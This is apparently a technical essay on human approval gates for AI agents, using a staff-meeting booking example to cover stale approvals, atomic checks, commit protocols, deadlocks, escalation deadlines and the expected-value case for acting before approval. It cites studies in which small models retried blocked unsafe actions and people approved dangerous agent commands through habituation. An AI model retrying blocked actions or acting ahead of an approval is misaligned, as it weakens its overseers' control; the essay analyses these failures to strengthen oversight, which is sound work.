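Rechecking everything is the simplest remedy to program. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from the company that makes the system, describes software that stores each decision with the version of the company's rules and a hash of the system's state, and refuses the action if either has changed. But if an approval rests on 20 facts and each has a 95% chance of staying the same during the wait, all 20 stay the same only 36% of the time (0.95^20). An agent that keeps working can even void its own approval if the hash covers its workspace, since adding a line to the draft programme would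 change the hash.

PunkGo, the system described in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), uses a milder form. It reruns all its usual permission checks on an approved action, because the agent's rights may have changed during the wait. It checks only whether the current rules allow the action, so a harmless change doesn't block the action.

### Resuming after a yes

The agent can combine these remedies when the manager's answer arrives. Ordinary software should carry out the following procedure, so that it doesn't depend on the model's memory of the request:

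1. **Before asking, save what the approval rests on.** This includes the exact contract, the version of the plan, the facts the manager will see and the conditions for going ahead.
2. **Match the answer to the request.** Check that the approver still has the authority to give it, and that the approval is unused and has not expired.
3. **Compare the action with the approved one.** If the agent has changed the contract or the part of the plan that the manager approved, ask again.
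4. **Get the current facts from their source.** Ask the venue for its price and availability, and the budget system for the balance.
5. **Test the conditions.** If they all hold, continue, after updating details that don't matter, such as the name of a contact. If one fails or the agent can't test it, stop and try to repair the problem or ask again.
6. **Reserve the money and mark the approval as used.**
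7. **Check and act in a single operation.**
8. **Record the result.** Release the dependent steps only after the venue has confirmed the contract.

The version numbers saved in the first step should come from the software's own record of what it read. Zheng and colleagues also tested a check that used the version number the model put in its request. That check let through unsafe actions in 4.9% of cases, while the same check with the software's number let through none. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number matched the new version, so the outdated action passed.

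The seventh step is necessary because the conditions can still change in the short time between testing them and signing. When Zheng and colleagues timed a change to fall in that interval, software that checked first and then wrote was no safer than software that didn't check at all, and 45.5% of its actions were unsafe. When changes came at random times, the figure was at most 0.2%. The risk is therefore small for a single action, but it adds up for a company whose agents perform thousands a day.

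An atomic operation closes the gap because no other change can come between its parts. If the venue's bookings were in a database that the agent could write to, the operation would be:

set status to "booked" where room = "Hall A" and status = "free" and price ≤ 18,100

The database checks the conditions and makes the booking in a single operation. If the price has risen, it changes nothing and reports that no booking matched. Few venues offer this, but the agent can get a similar effect by sending an acceptance that is valid only at the stated price and date. It can also get a new hold that covers both the price and the date, and sign before the hold expires.

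An atomic operation in one system doesn't stop facts in another from changing. The venue's database can't detect a cut to the company's meeting budget, so the agent reserves the money first. Lyu and colleagues recommend that the agent block an irreversible action that depends on an outside rule or permission nobody can hold in place until the action is complete.

On Wednesday, the staff-meeting agent reaches the fifth step, where the price of 18,600 euros fails the condition. The hold lapsed only two hours ago, so the agent first asks the venue to honour the old price. If the venue agrees, all the conditions are met again and the manager's approval covers the contract. If it doesn't, the agent gets a new hold at 18,600 euros and goes back to the manager, pointing out that only 2,000 euros would be left for a speaker.

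The software also has to tell the agent why it refused an action, or the agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and counted how often four small models tried to repeat them. When the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models tried again in 48.2% of cases. With current data, the rate was 26.6%. When the message also included the failed condition and its present value, the rate was 1.6%. Even with a clear message, the check still has to block every attempt.

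### Asking the same person too often

Rechecking can produce more requests, and people who get many may approve them by reflex, as users of Anthropic's coding agent probably often did. They might then approve a second request for the same contract without considering it. The studies of stale approvals don't measure this effect, but the risk is a good reason to ask again only when the change matters.

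The manager can prevent many repeat requests by approving a range. An approval for "this room on this date, for up to 18,100 euros" would cover a small price rise without another request. The agent can suggest the range, but the manager should decide it, because a very wide range would amount to approving contracts nobody has seen.

Reusing earlier decisions is riskier. Bindschaedler and colleagues examined public records of human decisions and calculated how many reviews a system could skip if it repeated the earlier decision whenever a matching case came up. For code changes written by agents, it could skip only 0.9%, because almost every case was new. For suggestions to writers, it could skip 72.0%, but the reused decision differed from what the person had decided in about 38% of the skipped cases. These cases counted as matching if the preceding text and the prompt were the same, even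 if the suggestion or the writer was different. An old decision is safe to reuse only if the match, or a separate check, covers everything the decision depended on.

When the agent has to ask again, it can keep the question short. The manager needs to know that the price has risen by 600 euros, the meeting is now 500 euros over budget and the other terms are the same. The full contract can go below. The new total matters as much as the difference, because small increases can each look acceptable even when their total is not.

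The agent should also secure the new terms before it asks again. If the terms changed during half of all reviews, independently each time, the agent would need two requests on average and more than three in one case out of eight. At 50 hours per answer, those longer cases would take more than a week. If the agent first gets a new hold that covers the price and lasts longer than the manager usually takes to answer, the second request will probably be the last.

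## When no answer comes: time limits, deadlocks and lost decisions

Rechecking the terms helps only if the manager answers. Suppose the venue and the coach company hold their places until 5 p.m. on Friday, and by Thursday nobody has heard from the finance manager. The budget system still has 21,400 euros reserved, and the agent can't tell whether the manager is ill, undecided or unaware of the request. This situation resembles a well-known weakness of two-phase commit.

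### Stuck after a promise

In two-phase commit, a participant that has voted yes must wait for the coordinator's decision, however long that takes. Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, uses three computers to illustrate the problem, the first of which is the coordinator. The third votes yes, and the other two crash before it hears the result. The second may have carried out an order to commit before crashing, or one of the two may have aborted, so the third can't safely do either. It has to keep its records locked until another computer recovers.

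A missing vote is much easier to handle. Gray and Lamport explain in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2004) that the coordinator can abort if a vote doesn't arrive in time, because nobody can have committed yet. But the protocol blocks if the coordinator fails after every participant has promised to commit.

A manager's silence counts as a missing vote, so until an approval is on record, the agent's software can abandon the plan at any time without contradicting a decision. The suppliers are in a worse position because, if the agent's server fails on Thursday, they can't tell whether the manager approved the plan just before. If their promises had no end date, they would have to keep the room and the coaches free until someone repaired the server.

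### An extra round of messages

Skeen's solution, three-phase commit, adds a round between the vote and the decision:

1. The coordinator collects the votes as before.
2. If every vote is yes, it sends "prepare to commit" and waits for all participants to acknowledge the message.
3. Only then does it send "commit".

If the coordinator crashes, the remaining computers choose a backup. If the backup hasn't received "prepare to commit", nobody can have committed, so it aborts. If it has received the message, everyone must have voted yes, so it commits. Before announcing the decision, it brings the others into its own state, so that if it crashes too, the next backup will decide the same way.

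This works as long as running computers can always reach each other and the network reliably reports when one has crashed. If a broken connection splits the participants into two groups, each may treat the other as crashed. The group that received the "prepare to commit" message could then commit while the other aborts.

Gray and Lamport criticise such repairs because they knew of no non-blocking protocol with a complete algorithm that anyone had proved to meet a clear standard of correctness. A classic textbook, for example, doesn't explain what a computer should do if two others both claim to be the coordinator. Gray and Lamport's own protocol, Paxos Commit, uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and can continue as long as *F* + 1 of them are working, so a system with three coordinators keeps working if one fails.

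These protocols protect a decision from machine failures, but they can't make a manager decide. A company could use Paxos Commit for its approval records. Three-phase commit would require the venue and the coach company to contact each other and complete the booking without the agent, which few suppliers would agree to. Three-phase commit also relies on detecting failures, and the software can't distinguish a manager who is still thinking from one who is on holiday. If it wrongly classes the manager as away and asks a deputy, both may answer, which repeats the problem of the two coordinators.

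### Deciding alone and repairing the result

Databases also have a cruder escape. A participant that has waited too long, or the person operating it, decides alone whether to commit or roll back. Software makers call this a heuristic decision. The participant must record its choice, according to Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes*, so that the system can compare it with the coordinator's decision later. If the two differ, or nobody can establish what happened, there are four possible outcomes:

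| Outcome | What happened | Staff-meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rollback | The decision was to commit, but some or all participants had rolled back | The manager approves, but both suppliers have given their places away |
| Heuristic commit | The decision was to roll back, but all participants had committed | The manager refuses, but both suppliers have turned their holds into bookings |
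| Heuristic mixed | Some participants committed and others rolled back | The company has a venue but no coaches |
| Heuristic hazard | Nobody knows what some participants did | The coach company isn't replying |

Red Hat explains that people usually have to repair these cases because an automatic repair would need to know what the data means. IBM's *When to force commit and rollback operations and when to cancel resynchronization* tells operators to gather information from the systems involved before deciding, starting with the one where the transaction began. An operator who guesses wrong must find out what the other systems did and make the records agree. The University of Washington's *Heuristic Commit* adds that once the coordinator recovers, the system must look for wrong guesses and compensate for them.

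When a hold has an end date, both parties have agreed in advance that the supplier can release it alone at that point. The supplier breaks no promise by doing so, but the result can still be inconsistent. According to HCL Software's *Independent actions that result in heuristic decisions*, this happens when a participant promises to commit but then rolls back, and the coordinator decides to commit. If the coach hold lapses at 5:00 on Friday and the manager approves at 5:30, the agent could sign for a venue that guests can't reach. The recheck before signing therefore has to cover every hold, including the coaches.

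The record matters just as much when a person steps in. If a colleague releases the coaches while the agent's server is down, the agent has to find a note of this when it restarts, or it will continue as if it still had them.

### How a deadlock forms

A blocked participant can continue once the coordinator recovers. In a deadlock, everyone may be in perfect working order, and waiting longer doesn't help. In 1971, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that must all be true:

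1. **Exclusive use.** Only one task at a time can use a resource.
2. **Hold and wait.** Tasks keep what they have while they wait for more.
3. **No preemption.** Nobody can take a resource away from a task before it has finished.
4. **Circular wait.** Each task in a circle holds something that the next one needs.

In their traffic example, four cars are at the corners of a square, and each needs the space occupied by the car in front. They also note that people and information can be resources, which makes the idea useful for approvals.

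A wait-for graph shows such circles. Each agent or person is a node, and an arrow from one to another means that the first is waiting for the second. A circle of arrows is a deadlock if each party in it can be unblocked only by the one it is waiting for.

If several people could give the same answer, a circle of waiting doesn't prove a deadlock. Coffman and colleagues describe a way to check for deadlock when resources are interchangeable. The software assumes that every task whose needs it can meet now will finish and return what it holds. It then looks for tasks that could finish once those resources are free, and repeats until it finds no more. Any tasks left over are deadlocked. If a deputy can also approve the contract and isn't waiting for anything, the agent still has a way forward.

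### Three deadlocks around an approval

| Situation | Who waits for whom | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| The manager wants a coach quote | Manager → agent → manager | The agent fetches the quote during the suspension |
| Two agents need the same two rooms | Manager 1 → agent 2 → manager 2 → agent 1 → manager 1 | One agent releases its room |
| The manager is waiting for a cost report | Manager → agent → manager | The agent writes a provisional report |

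Suppose the 900 euros for the coaches comes from a price list, and the manager wants a written quote before approving the venue. The agent has suspended the whole run, so it won't ask for a quote until the manager approves or refuses. The software can avoid this deadlock by accepting a third answer, "I need more information". That answer should resume the agent for this one question only, and limit it to read-only calls or harmless enquiries. The contract stays pending while the agent gets the quote and adds it to the request. The manager could also phone the coach company for the quote.

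The staff-meeting agent has a hold on Hall A and also needs Hall B for lunch. Another agent in the company is planning a training day on the same date, and it has a hold on Hall B and needs Hall A. Each agent keeps its room until its own manager decides, and neither manager will approve an event until both rooms are available. Each manager is therefore waiting for the other to decide, and may not know that the other event exists.

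Coffman and colleagues give three rules that prevent such a circle, each by removing one of the conditions. An agent could request both rooms together and get either both or neither, though this can leave rooms unused for long periods. It could release its first room if it can't get the second, which works well only if it can easily get the first one back. Or every agent could request rooms in the same order, Hall A before Hall B. The training agent would then wait for Hall A without holding Hall B, so the staff-meeting agent could take both. A fixed order adds little overhead, but every agent has to follow it.

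The last step of the staff-meeting plan is a report on the final cost. The manager wants to read it before signing, but the agent can't write it until it has a signed price. Unlike with the missing quote, the manager hasn't asked for anything and may not know that the run has stopped. The agent can send a forecast now, with the venue's price marked as provisional, and a final version later. If the manager won't accept a forecast, someone has to point out that the final report can't be written before the manager signs.

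A reminder that lists the paused steps would help here, because the manager would see the report among them. The request could also include the question "Are you waiting for anything before you decide?" The answer can reveal a dependency that isn't in the software's own records. The question is even more useful if the manager is waiting for an accountant who is waiting for the report, because no tool call connects those two people.

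### Choosing which task gives way

Coffman and colleagues suggest breaking an existing deadlock by cancelling the tasks involved, either all together or one at a time until the rest can continue. They also describe a less wasteful method, which assigns a penalty to taking away each type of resource and looks for the set that breaks the deadlock with the lowest total penalty.

In the first and third cases, the easiest solution is for the agent to do a little more work. In the second, one event has to lose its room. Suppose the staff-meeting agent can release Hall A for free, but then has a 30% chance of losing it to another customer and having to pay 1,500 euros more elsewhere. If the training agent can move to another date for 300 euros, moving the training day costs the company less on average than the expected 450 euros for releasing the hall, even though the 300-euro fee is certain. The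 comparison should also include work the agents would have to repeat and time the managers have already spent on their reviews.

Neither agent should make this choice alone. If both release their rooms at once, each may take the one it was missing, which recreates the deadlock with the rooms swapped. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes similar loops among robots, in which resolving one deadlock causes another that leads back to the first. A shared rule prevents this, such as letting the older request keep its room if the costs are similar. A task that gives way should keep its original start date when it tries again, so that it eventually becomes the oldest and doesn't lose every time.

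Although software can make an agent give up a room, it can't take over a manager's decision. Skipping the approval would end any of the three circular waits, but it would also defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

### Detecting and preventing circles

Language models don't reliably avoid deadlocks by themselves. *DPBench* (2026) tested five models in groups of five agents that claimed shared resources at the same moment. Without communication between the agents, the groups deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, the best result, and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst. Many of these deadlocks occurred because agents often chose to wait by default, rather than because each held a resource the next one needed. Remembering earlier rounds made no measurable difference. Newer models may do better, but software that enforces a fixed order for claiming resources would work with any model.

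*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks for circular waits. A language model writes a list of actions for each character in a video game, including instructions to wait. A character can wait for another to start or finish a step, or for something in the game to change, such as a pot of soup being ready. Before recording that character *i* is waiting for character *j*, the software checks whether *j* is already waiting for *i*, directly or through others. If so, it has found a deadlock and asks the model for a new plan. Each character normally waits for at most one other, so the check is fast enough to run continuously.

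SyncPlan (You et al.) completed 96.1% of tasks in the standard version of Overcooked, a cooking game, compared with 91.3% for the best competing method based on a language model. Its training penalized deadlocks more heavily than any other failure. The main comparisons vary the training and a separate detector for outdated plans, so they don't show how much the deadlock check contributed.

SyncPlan represents only waits between characters as arrows, so a wait for anything else, such as the soup, can't form part of a circle. If a developer treated a manager's approval as an outside condition like the soup, the software would miss all three deadlocks above. To detect them, it has to include the managers as nodes and track what they are waiting for.

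Another approach is to design workflows that cannot deadlock. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes a method in which a developer or a model writes one workflow for all participants, and software derives a separate program for each agent. Each decision has one owner, and the derived programs send the owner's choice of branch to the others. In one example, a person reviews a plan while an agent carries it out, and an orchestrator combines the criticism with the result. The agent may finish first, so the orchestrator must be programmed to expect the criticism and wait for it.

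Bollig and colleagues prove that the programs can't deadlock while exchanging messages, and a proof checker has verified all their results. The proof treats a human review as a step with an unpredictable result and doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will finish. It also covers only messages in the workflow, so it doesn't rule out a circular wait if the reviewer privately decides to wait for a document from another agent.

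### Why a run can end without succeeding

Wei argues that a run in Graph Harness must end because its plan has a fixed number of steps and no circular dependencies. Some unfinished step can therefore always change state. Each step has a time limit and a maximum number of retries, each approval has its own time limit, and a step that has ended never becomes active again. If step *v* may take *τ<sub>v</sub>* per attempt and has *b<sub>v</sub>* retries, the whole run takes at most

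Σ *τ<sub>v</sub>* (*b<sub>v</sub>* + 1) + Σ *T*<sub>human</sub>

where the second sum adds up the time limits of all approvals. With ten steps of up to five minutes, two retries each and one approval with a limit of 72 hours, the run ends within 74.5 hours. If the approval times out, the software cancels that step. It also has to cancel the steps that need it, or they would stay pending forever.

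The argument assumes that the plan has no circular dependencies, which is true of the recorded plan in all three cases but false of the real situation. The first and third plans lack an arrow from the agent's work to the manager's decision. In the second case, neither plan has a circular dependency by itself, and one appears only when someone combines both plans with the rooms the agents hold.

Without a time limit, the agent would keep waiting. The time limit would end all of these runs, because the software would eventually cancel the approval. But the company would still have no meeting, and a new run with the same plan would get stuck in the same way. So when an approval times out, the software should check for a circle before it tries the same plan again.

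### What a time limit should do

| When the limit passes | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as refusal | No unapproved action takes place | The company loses a venue that the manager may have wanted |
| Treat silence as approval | The work continues | The agent signs a contract that nobody has reviewed |
| Ask someone else | The company may still get a decision in time | Two people may give different answers |
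| Release the holds but keep the request | Suppliers and colleagues can use the resources again | The room may be gone when the answer comes |

Silence should not count as approval for the venue contract, because the company wanted a person to look at it. That rule could make sense for a cheap and reversible action if the reviewer had agreed to it in advance, but such an action may not need individual approval at all. Treating silence as refusal is safer, and it is the rule in Graph Harness. The software should still record the result as "expired" rather than "refused", because a refusal would lead the agent to look for another venue when the manager may have no objection to this one.

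*Deadline-based Escalation in Process-Aware Information Systems*, by van der Aalst, Rosemann and Dumas, divides a workflow system's response to a late task into detecting the delay, deciding what to do and doing it. The system can act before the deadline if it predicts that a task will be late. In the paper's example, the system first lets an overdue task go ahead without one piece of information, then offers it to a wider group of people, and finally skips it.

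The first two levels suit approvals. If the manager is waiting for the cost report, the software can ask for a decision based on the forecast. If that doesn't help, it can ask a deputy. The third level would mean treating silence as approval, so the software should cancel the contract step instead of skipping the review. Van der Aalst and colleagues also describe a separate procedure for informing the people affected, negotiating a new deadline, or compensating for earlier steps and cancelling the case.

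They recommend monitoring more than people's workload, because a case waiting for outside information can fall further behind even when everyone has time to spare. A suspended agent uses almost no computing power, so a monitor that measures only system load would miss the delay.

For the staff meeting, the software can work backwards from the end of the holds at five on Friday. If a deputy usually takes 24 hours and signing takes one, it has to ask the deputy by four on Thursday:

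1. **Wednesday morning:** remind the manager, stating when the holds end and which steps are waiting.
2. **Thursday at four:** transfer the request to the deputy and tell the manager.
3. **Friday at five:** release the venue and the coaches and return the reserved money to the budget, but keep the request open.
4. **When it is too late to invite people:** close the request as expired and cancel the steps that needed it.

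The company should name the deputy in advance so that the agent can't choose one. Van der Aalst and colleagues warn that an escalation procedure can become the most popular route unless the company gives people reasons to follow the normal one. Managers may stop answering difficult requests if they learn that these move to someone else after three days.

### Lost, repeated and late decisions

A manager's decision can get lost before it reaches the software. If the connection fails just as the manager clicks "approve", the manager may assume that the agent is working while it is still waiting. The software should show the decision as received only after saving it. A reminder can then reveal the loss, because a manager who has already approved will see that the request is still pending. The request can get lost too, so the software should record whether the manager has opened it. If the manager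 hasn't opened it, someone should follow up by phone or another channel, but a manager who has opened it may only need more time.

Messages can also arrive twice, as Gray and Lamport assume in their network model. If the manager clicks "approve" twice, the software can recognise the repeat by the request's identifier. Payment systems use idempotency keys for the same purpose.

A request that receives two conflicting answers needs a stricter rule. Suppose the deputy approves the contract at ten on Friday and the manager, back from leave, refuses it at five past. The software can make the first answer final by keeping one record per request and letting its status change only once, from "pending" to "approved", "refused" or "expired". The deputy's approval then stands, and the manager's refusal has no effect because the request is no longer pending. The same rule settles the outcome if an approval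 arrives just as the time limit runs out.

The software shouldn't ignore the manager's later refusal. If the agent hasn't signed yet, the software can treat the refusal as a new instruction to stop. If the agent has already signed, the manager needs to know that and what cancelling would cost.

A late approval is most dangerous when the agent has already found a replacement. Suppose the request expires, the agent proposes a second venue and the deputy approves it. If the manager then approves the first request from an old email, the company could end up with two venues. Graph Harness prevents this because a cancelled step stays cancelled. The software should show the manager that the request has expired and which venue replaced it.

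If the software has released the holds but kept the request open, a late approval can still be useful. It needs the same checks as any other old approval.

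## When working ahead is worth the risk

A slow answer makes working ahead more tempting. Suppose the finance manager has allowed the agent to risk the 180-euro cancellation fee on the coaches, and the coach company raises its price by 20 euros a day as the meeting approaches. If the manager takes three days to decide on the venue, booking the coaches on Monday instead of waiting saves 60 euros. The agent is allowed to book early, but it still has to work out whether the likely saving justifies the risk of paying the fee.

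### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the chance that the manager approves the venue, *G* what the company gains from the early booking if the answer is yes, and *L* what it loses if the answer is no. Compared with waiting, the early booking is worth on average

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive if *pG* is greater than *L* − *pL*. Adding *pL* to both sides and dividing by *G* + *L* gives the break-even rule:

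*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

For the coaches, the threshold is 180 / (60 + 180) = 0.75. If the chance of approval is 0.9, booking early gains the company an average of 36 euros (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 180). At 0.6, it loses an average of 36 euros (0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 180).

An approval with changes counts as a yes only if the coach booking still fits.

The gain depends on how long the manager takes, so the threshold does too:

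| Wait for the answer | Saved by booking on Monday | Approval must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.33 euros | 98% |
| 1 day | 20 euros | 90% |
| 3 days | 60 euros | 75% |
| 1 week | 140 euros | 56% |

The possible loss can change during the wait. If the manager had also let the agent book the speaker early, that loss would rise from nothing to 2,500 euros when the free cancellation period ended. If a replacement speaker would cost 200 euros more, the agent should keep the booking past that point only if approval was more than 93% likely (2,500 / 2,700).

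### Waiting for two approvals

Suppose the head of personnel also has to approve the date. If each approver has a 0.9 chance of saying yes and they decide independently, the chance that both say yes is 0.81, and booking the coaches early gains 14.40 euros on average instead of 36. With a third such approver, the chance that all say yes falls to 0.73, and booking early loses about 5 euros on average.

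Decisions within one company are often related. For example, a spending freeze could lead both people to refuse. If each approval has a 0.9 chance, the chance of getting both is between 0.8 and 0.9, however the decisions are related. That is above the threshold of 0.75, so booking early is still worthwhile. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.8, the chance of getting both is between 0.7 and 0.8. The threshold falls inside that range, so the agent can't decide without knowing how the two decisions are related.

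The agent can also wait for one of the answers before booking. If the less certain approval arrives on Tuesday, only the one with a 0.9 chance is still pending. Booking then saves 40 euros instead of 60, which still gives an average gain of 18 euros.

### A cost model for agent software

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, applies the same comparison to speculative execution in chains of calls to language models. A correct guess about one call's result saves time, and a wrong one wastes the tokens the next call used. The expected value is

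EV = *P* × *L*<sub>value</sub> − (1 − *P*) × *C*<sub>spec</sub>

where *P* is the chance that the guess is useful, *L*<sub>value</sub> is the time saved multiplied by what a second is worth, and *C*<sub>spec</sub> is the price of the tokens. In one example, a program starts researching a topic before another program has finished choosing it. The early start costs 1.65 cents and could save five seconds, worth one cent each. It therefore pays if the guess is right more than 25% of the time (1.65 / 6.65).

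Operators can require a safety margin by setting a parameter, *α*, between 0 and 1. The software works ahead only if EV is at least (1 − *α*) × *C*<sub>spec</sub>. When *α* is 1, this is the break-even rule, and when *α* is 0, the expected gain has to cover the whole cost of a wrong guess. The margin suits cheap tokens better than bookings. For the coaches, any *α* below two-thirds would forbid the early booking even if approval were certain, because the 60-euro gain would be less than the required share of the 180-euro cost.

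To estimate *P*, the software starts with a typical value for that kind of step, gives it the weight of two past cases, and adds the real results as they arrive. With a starting value of 0.7, three successes and one failure give an estimate of (1.4 + 3) / (2 + 4) = 0.73. Fareed also offers a stricter version that uses the low end of the plausible range. An estimate of 0.85 with the weight of 100 cases has a low end of 0.80, which would be enough for the coaches. If the same estimate had the weight of only two cases, its low end would be well under 0.75.

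Before calculating whether running a step early is worthwhile, the software checks that the step meets at least one of three conditions: it has no side effects, it is safe to repeat because the second run replaces the first, or its effects stay in a queue until the real result arrives. A step that meets none of these may not run early, whatever the probability, because the formula counts wasted tokens but not the harm done by a mistaken email or payment. Fareed's heading for this test also mentions "compensable" steps, but the three conditions don't include them. Under this test, the agent could therefore prepare the coach order but not place it. Applying the break-even rule to a real booking goes further than Fareed does, and makes sense only if the fee covers all the damage.

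Fareed's evaluation uses five simulations that compare the formulas with their own predictions, without calling a language model. In one, stopping wrong guesses after 37% of their output cut the waste per failure by 56%. In another, the lowest acceptable probability was 0.19, although the decision rule gives 0.26 for the same inputs. The paper is useful for setting out the calculation, but it doesn't show that a working company would save money.

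### How far ahead to work

An agent can also work several steps ahead, starting a third step on the assumption that the first two will turn out as expected. In *SPECHOP*, Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi (2026) worked out how much time this saves for agents that answer a question through several web searches in a row. As in Ye and colleagues' system, a fast model guesses each search result, but the agent can run several searches ahead instead of one.

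Suppose the agent has up to *k* searches in progress, and each guess is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. One round then advances the task by an average of

*μ* = 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*<sup>*k*−1</sup> = (1 − *p*<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *p*)

steps. A long task with *N* steps takes about

*N* × [*T*<sub>model</sub> + (1 − 1/*μ*) × *T*<sub>guess</sub> + (1/*μ*) × *T*<sub>real</sub>]

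where the three times are those the model needs to write its part, the guess needs and the real search needs. If the slow step is an approval and guessing takes almost no time, the average wait per step shrinks to 1/*μ* of its normal length:

| Steps in progress at once | Wait per step if *p* = 0.9 | Wait per step if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 63% |
| 3 | 37% | 51% |
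| 5 | 24% | 43% |
| No limit | 10% | 40% |

If a plan has many approvals in a row and each takes a day, an agent that keeps three requests open at once would need only a little over a third of a day per approval, provided each request has a 0.9 chance of being approved. If that chance is 0.6, opening more than three requests at once saves little additional time, because the later ones usually depend on an earlier one that fails.

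Measured time savings also level off as more searches run at once. Saberi and colleagues used GPT-4o to guess web search results on three sets of questions, and it was right 45% to 68% of the time. With two searches in progress, the agent took 74% to 81% of its normal time. With three it took 66% to 75%, and with no limit 60% to 71%. Answer quality hardly changed. The researchers calculated these times by replaying the events in a single thread, so a live system might save somewhat less.

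The extra speed requires extra work. On one set of questions, keeping three searches in progress raised the number of real searches per question from 5.5 to 10.7, and the cost from 6 to 16 cents. A search engine can handle that, but if the slow step is a person's approval, the extra searches become extra requests for that person to review, many of them about plans that an earlier refusal has already ended. A manager who must read twice as many requests will probably take longer over each, which would offset some of the time saved.

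### How often people approve

Published approval rates vary enormously with the type of request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. In the group that had to approve every action, 34 people approved 94.1% of the 11 actions that the day's tasks required, and 40.3% of the seven that went beyond them:

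| Action beyond the task | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add travel insurance for 12 dollars | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a lounge pass for 25 dollars | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

The average over all 18 actions was about 73%, a poor prediction for nearly all of them. No real money or data was at stake, so people may have been more generous or less attentive than they would be with their own accounts.

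Programmers approve far more, at least when asked about a single command. To find out how carefully they read, Anthropic had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a prompt for an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most such prompts.

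Surveys also suggest that many approvals involve little thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said so. The developers were reporting their own habits, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers.

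Reviews of finished code look very different. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects during 2025. The share of reviews approving the code rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, while the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most reviews without an approval contained only comments, so an agent that treated them all as refusals would be much too pessimistic. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments over time, which suggests they were looking less closely, though the agents' code may also have improved.

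### How long they take

People in Yan's experiment took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. They were already at the screen, so this measures how long a decision takes once someone is looking at it.

The wait for a pull request also includes the time before anyone looks at it. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from opening a request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones, perhaps because the reviewers had longer queues. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026. The median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. Of these requests, 44.3% had no human reviewer on record, so the agent's user may be the only person who looked at many of them. The figures also leave out requests that people refused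 or ignored.

If the finance manager answered as fast as those code reviewers, booking the coaches early would rarely be worth the risk. With a 3.9-hour wait, booking early would save about 3 euros, so it would make sense only if approval were more than 98% likely. With a 13.5-hour wait, the threshold would be 94%. These studies cover simulated errands and code, so they are weak evidence of how long a manager takes to decide on an 18,000-euro contract.

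Many companies also gain little from a faster result. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that only five of the 20 deployed agents it studied closely had to respond in real time. Seven of the others included human review with relaxed timing. If nobody is waiting for the result, *G* may be close to zero, so even a small possible loss is a good reason to wait.

### One action is not the average

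The 97% approval rate for single actions in Anthropic's coding agent can be too high a value of *p* for a risky request. Suppose people approve 99.5% of 950 routine requests and half of 50 risky ones. The overall rate is 97%, but *p* for a risky request is 0.5. If the request awaiting approval is a risky one, booking the coaches early would lose an average of 60 euros.

The venue contract is probably closer to the whole plans that Anthropic's users reviewed, of which they approved 61%. At that approval rate, the early booking would lose about 34 euros on average. The manager's decisions on similar contracts would be the best evidence, but there may be only a handful.

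Even a person's own approval record can be a poor guide to what they want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and a third of those asked said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A high *p* can therefore mean that the person is approving requests without checking them, in which case the agent will often predict the approval correctly but will sometimes be wrong about what the person wanted.

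Averages are especially misleading if refusals cluster on the actions that cost the most to undo. Suppose an agent makes ten early bookings, each of which saves 60 euros if approved. The approval rate is 80% and the average cancellation fee is 180 euros, so the formula gives an expected total gain of 120 euros. But if the eight approved bookings had fees of 100 euros and the two refused ones had fees of 500, the company would lose 520 euros (8 × 60 − 2 × 500).

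There is some evidence of such clustering. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to allow read-only access than other requests, 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion, and 56.1% would never give an agent full control of the computer. But these are stated intentions, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Clustering is therefore more likely where people read the request, as a manager presumably would with a large contract. An agent can reduce the problem by estimating *p* separately for each type and size of action.

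### A good bet is not a permission

The formula counts every euro equally, no matter who pays it. If the agent sends the invitations early, the company gains three days' notice, but guests who buy train tickets bear part of the loss if approval is refused. Adding the cost of their tickets to *L* raises the threshold, but it doesn't mean the guests have agreed to the risk. The company would at least have to promise to refund them.

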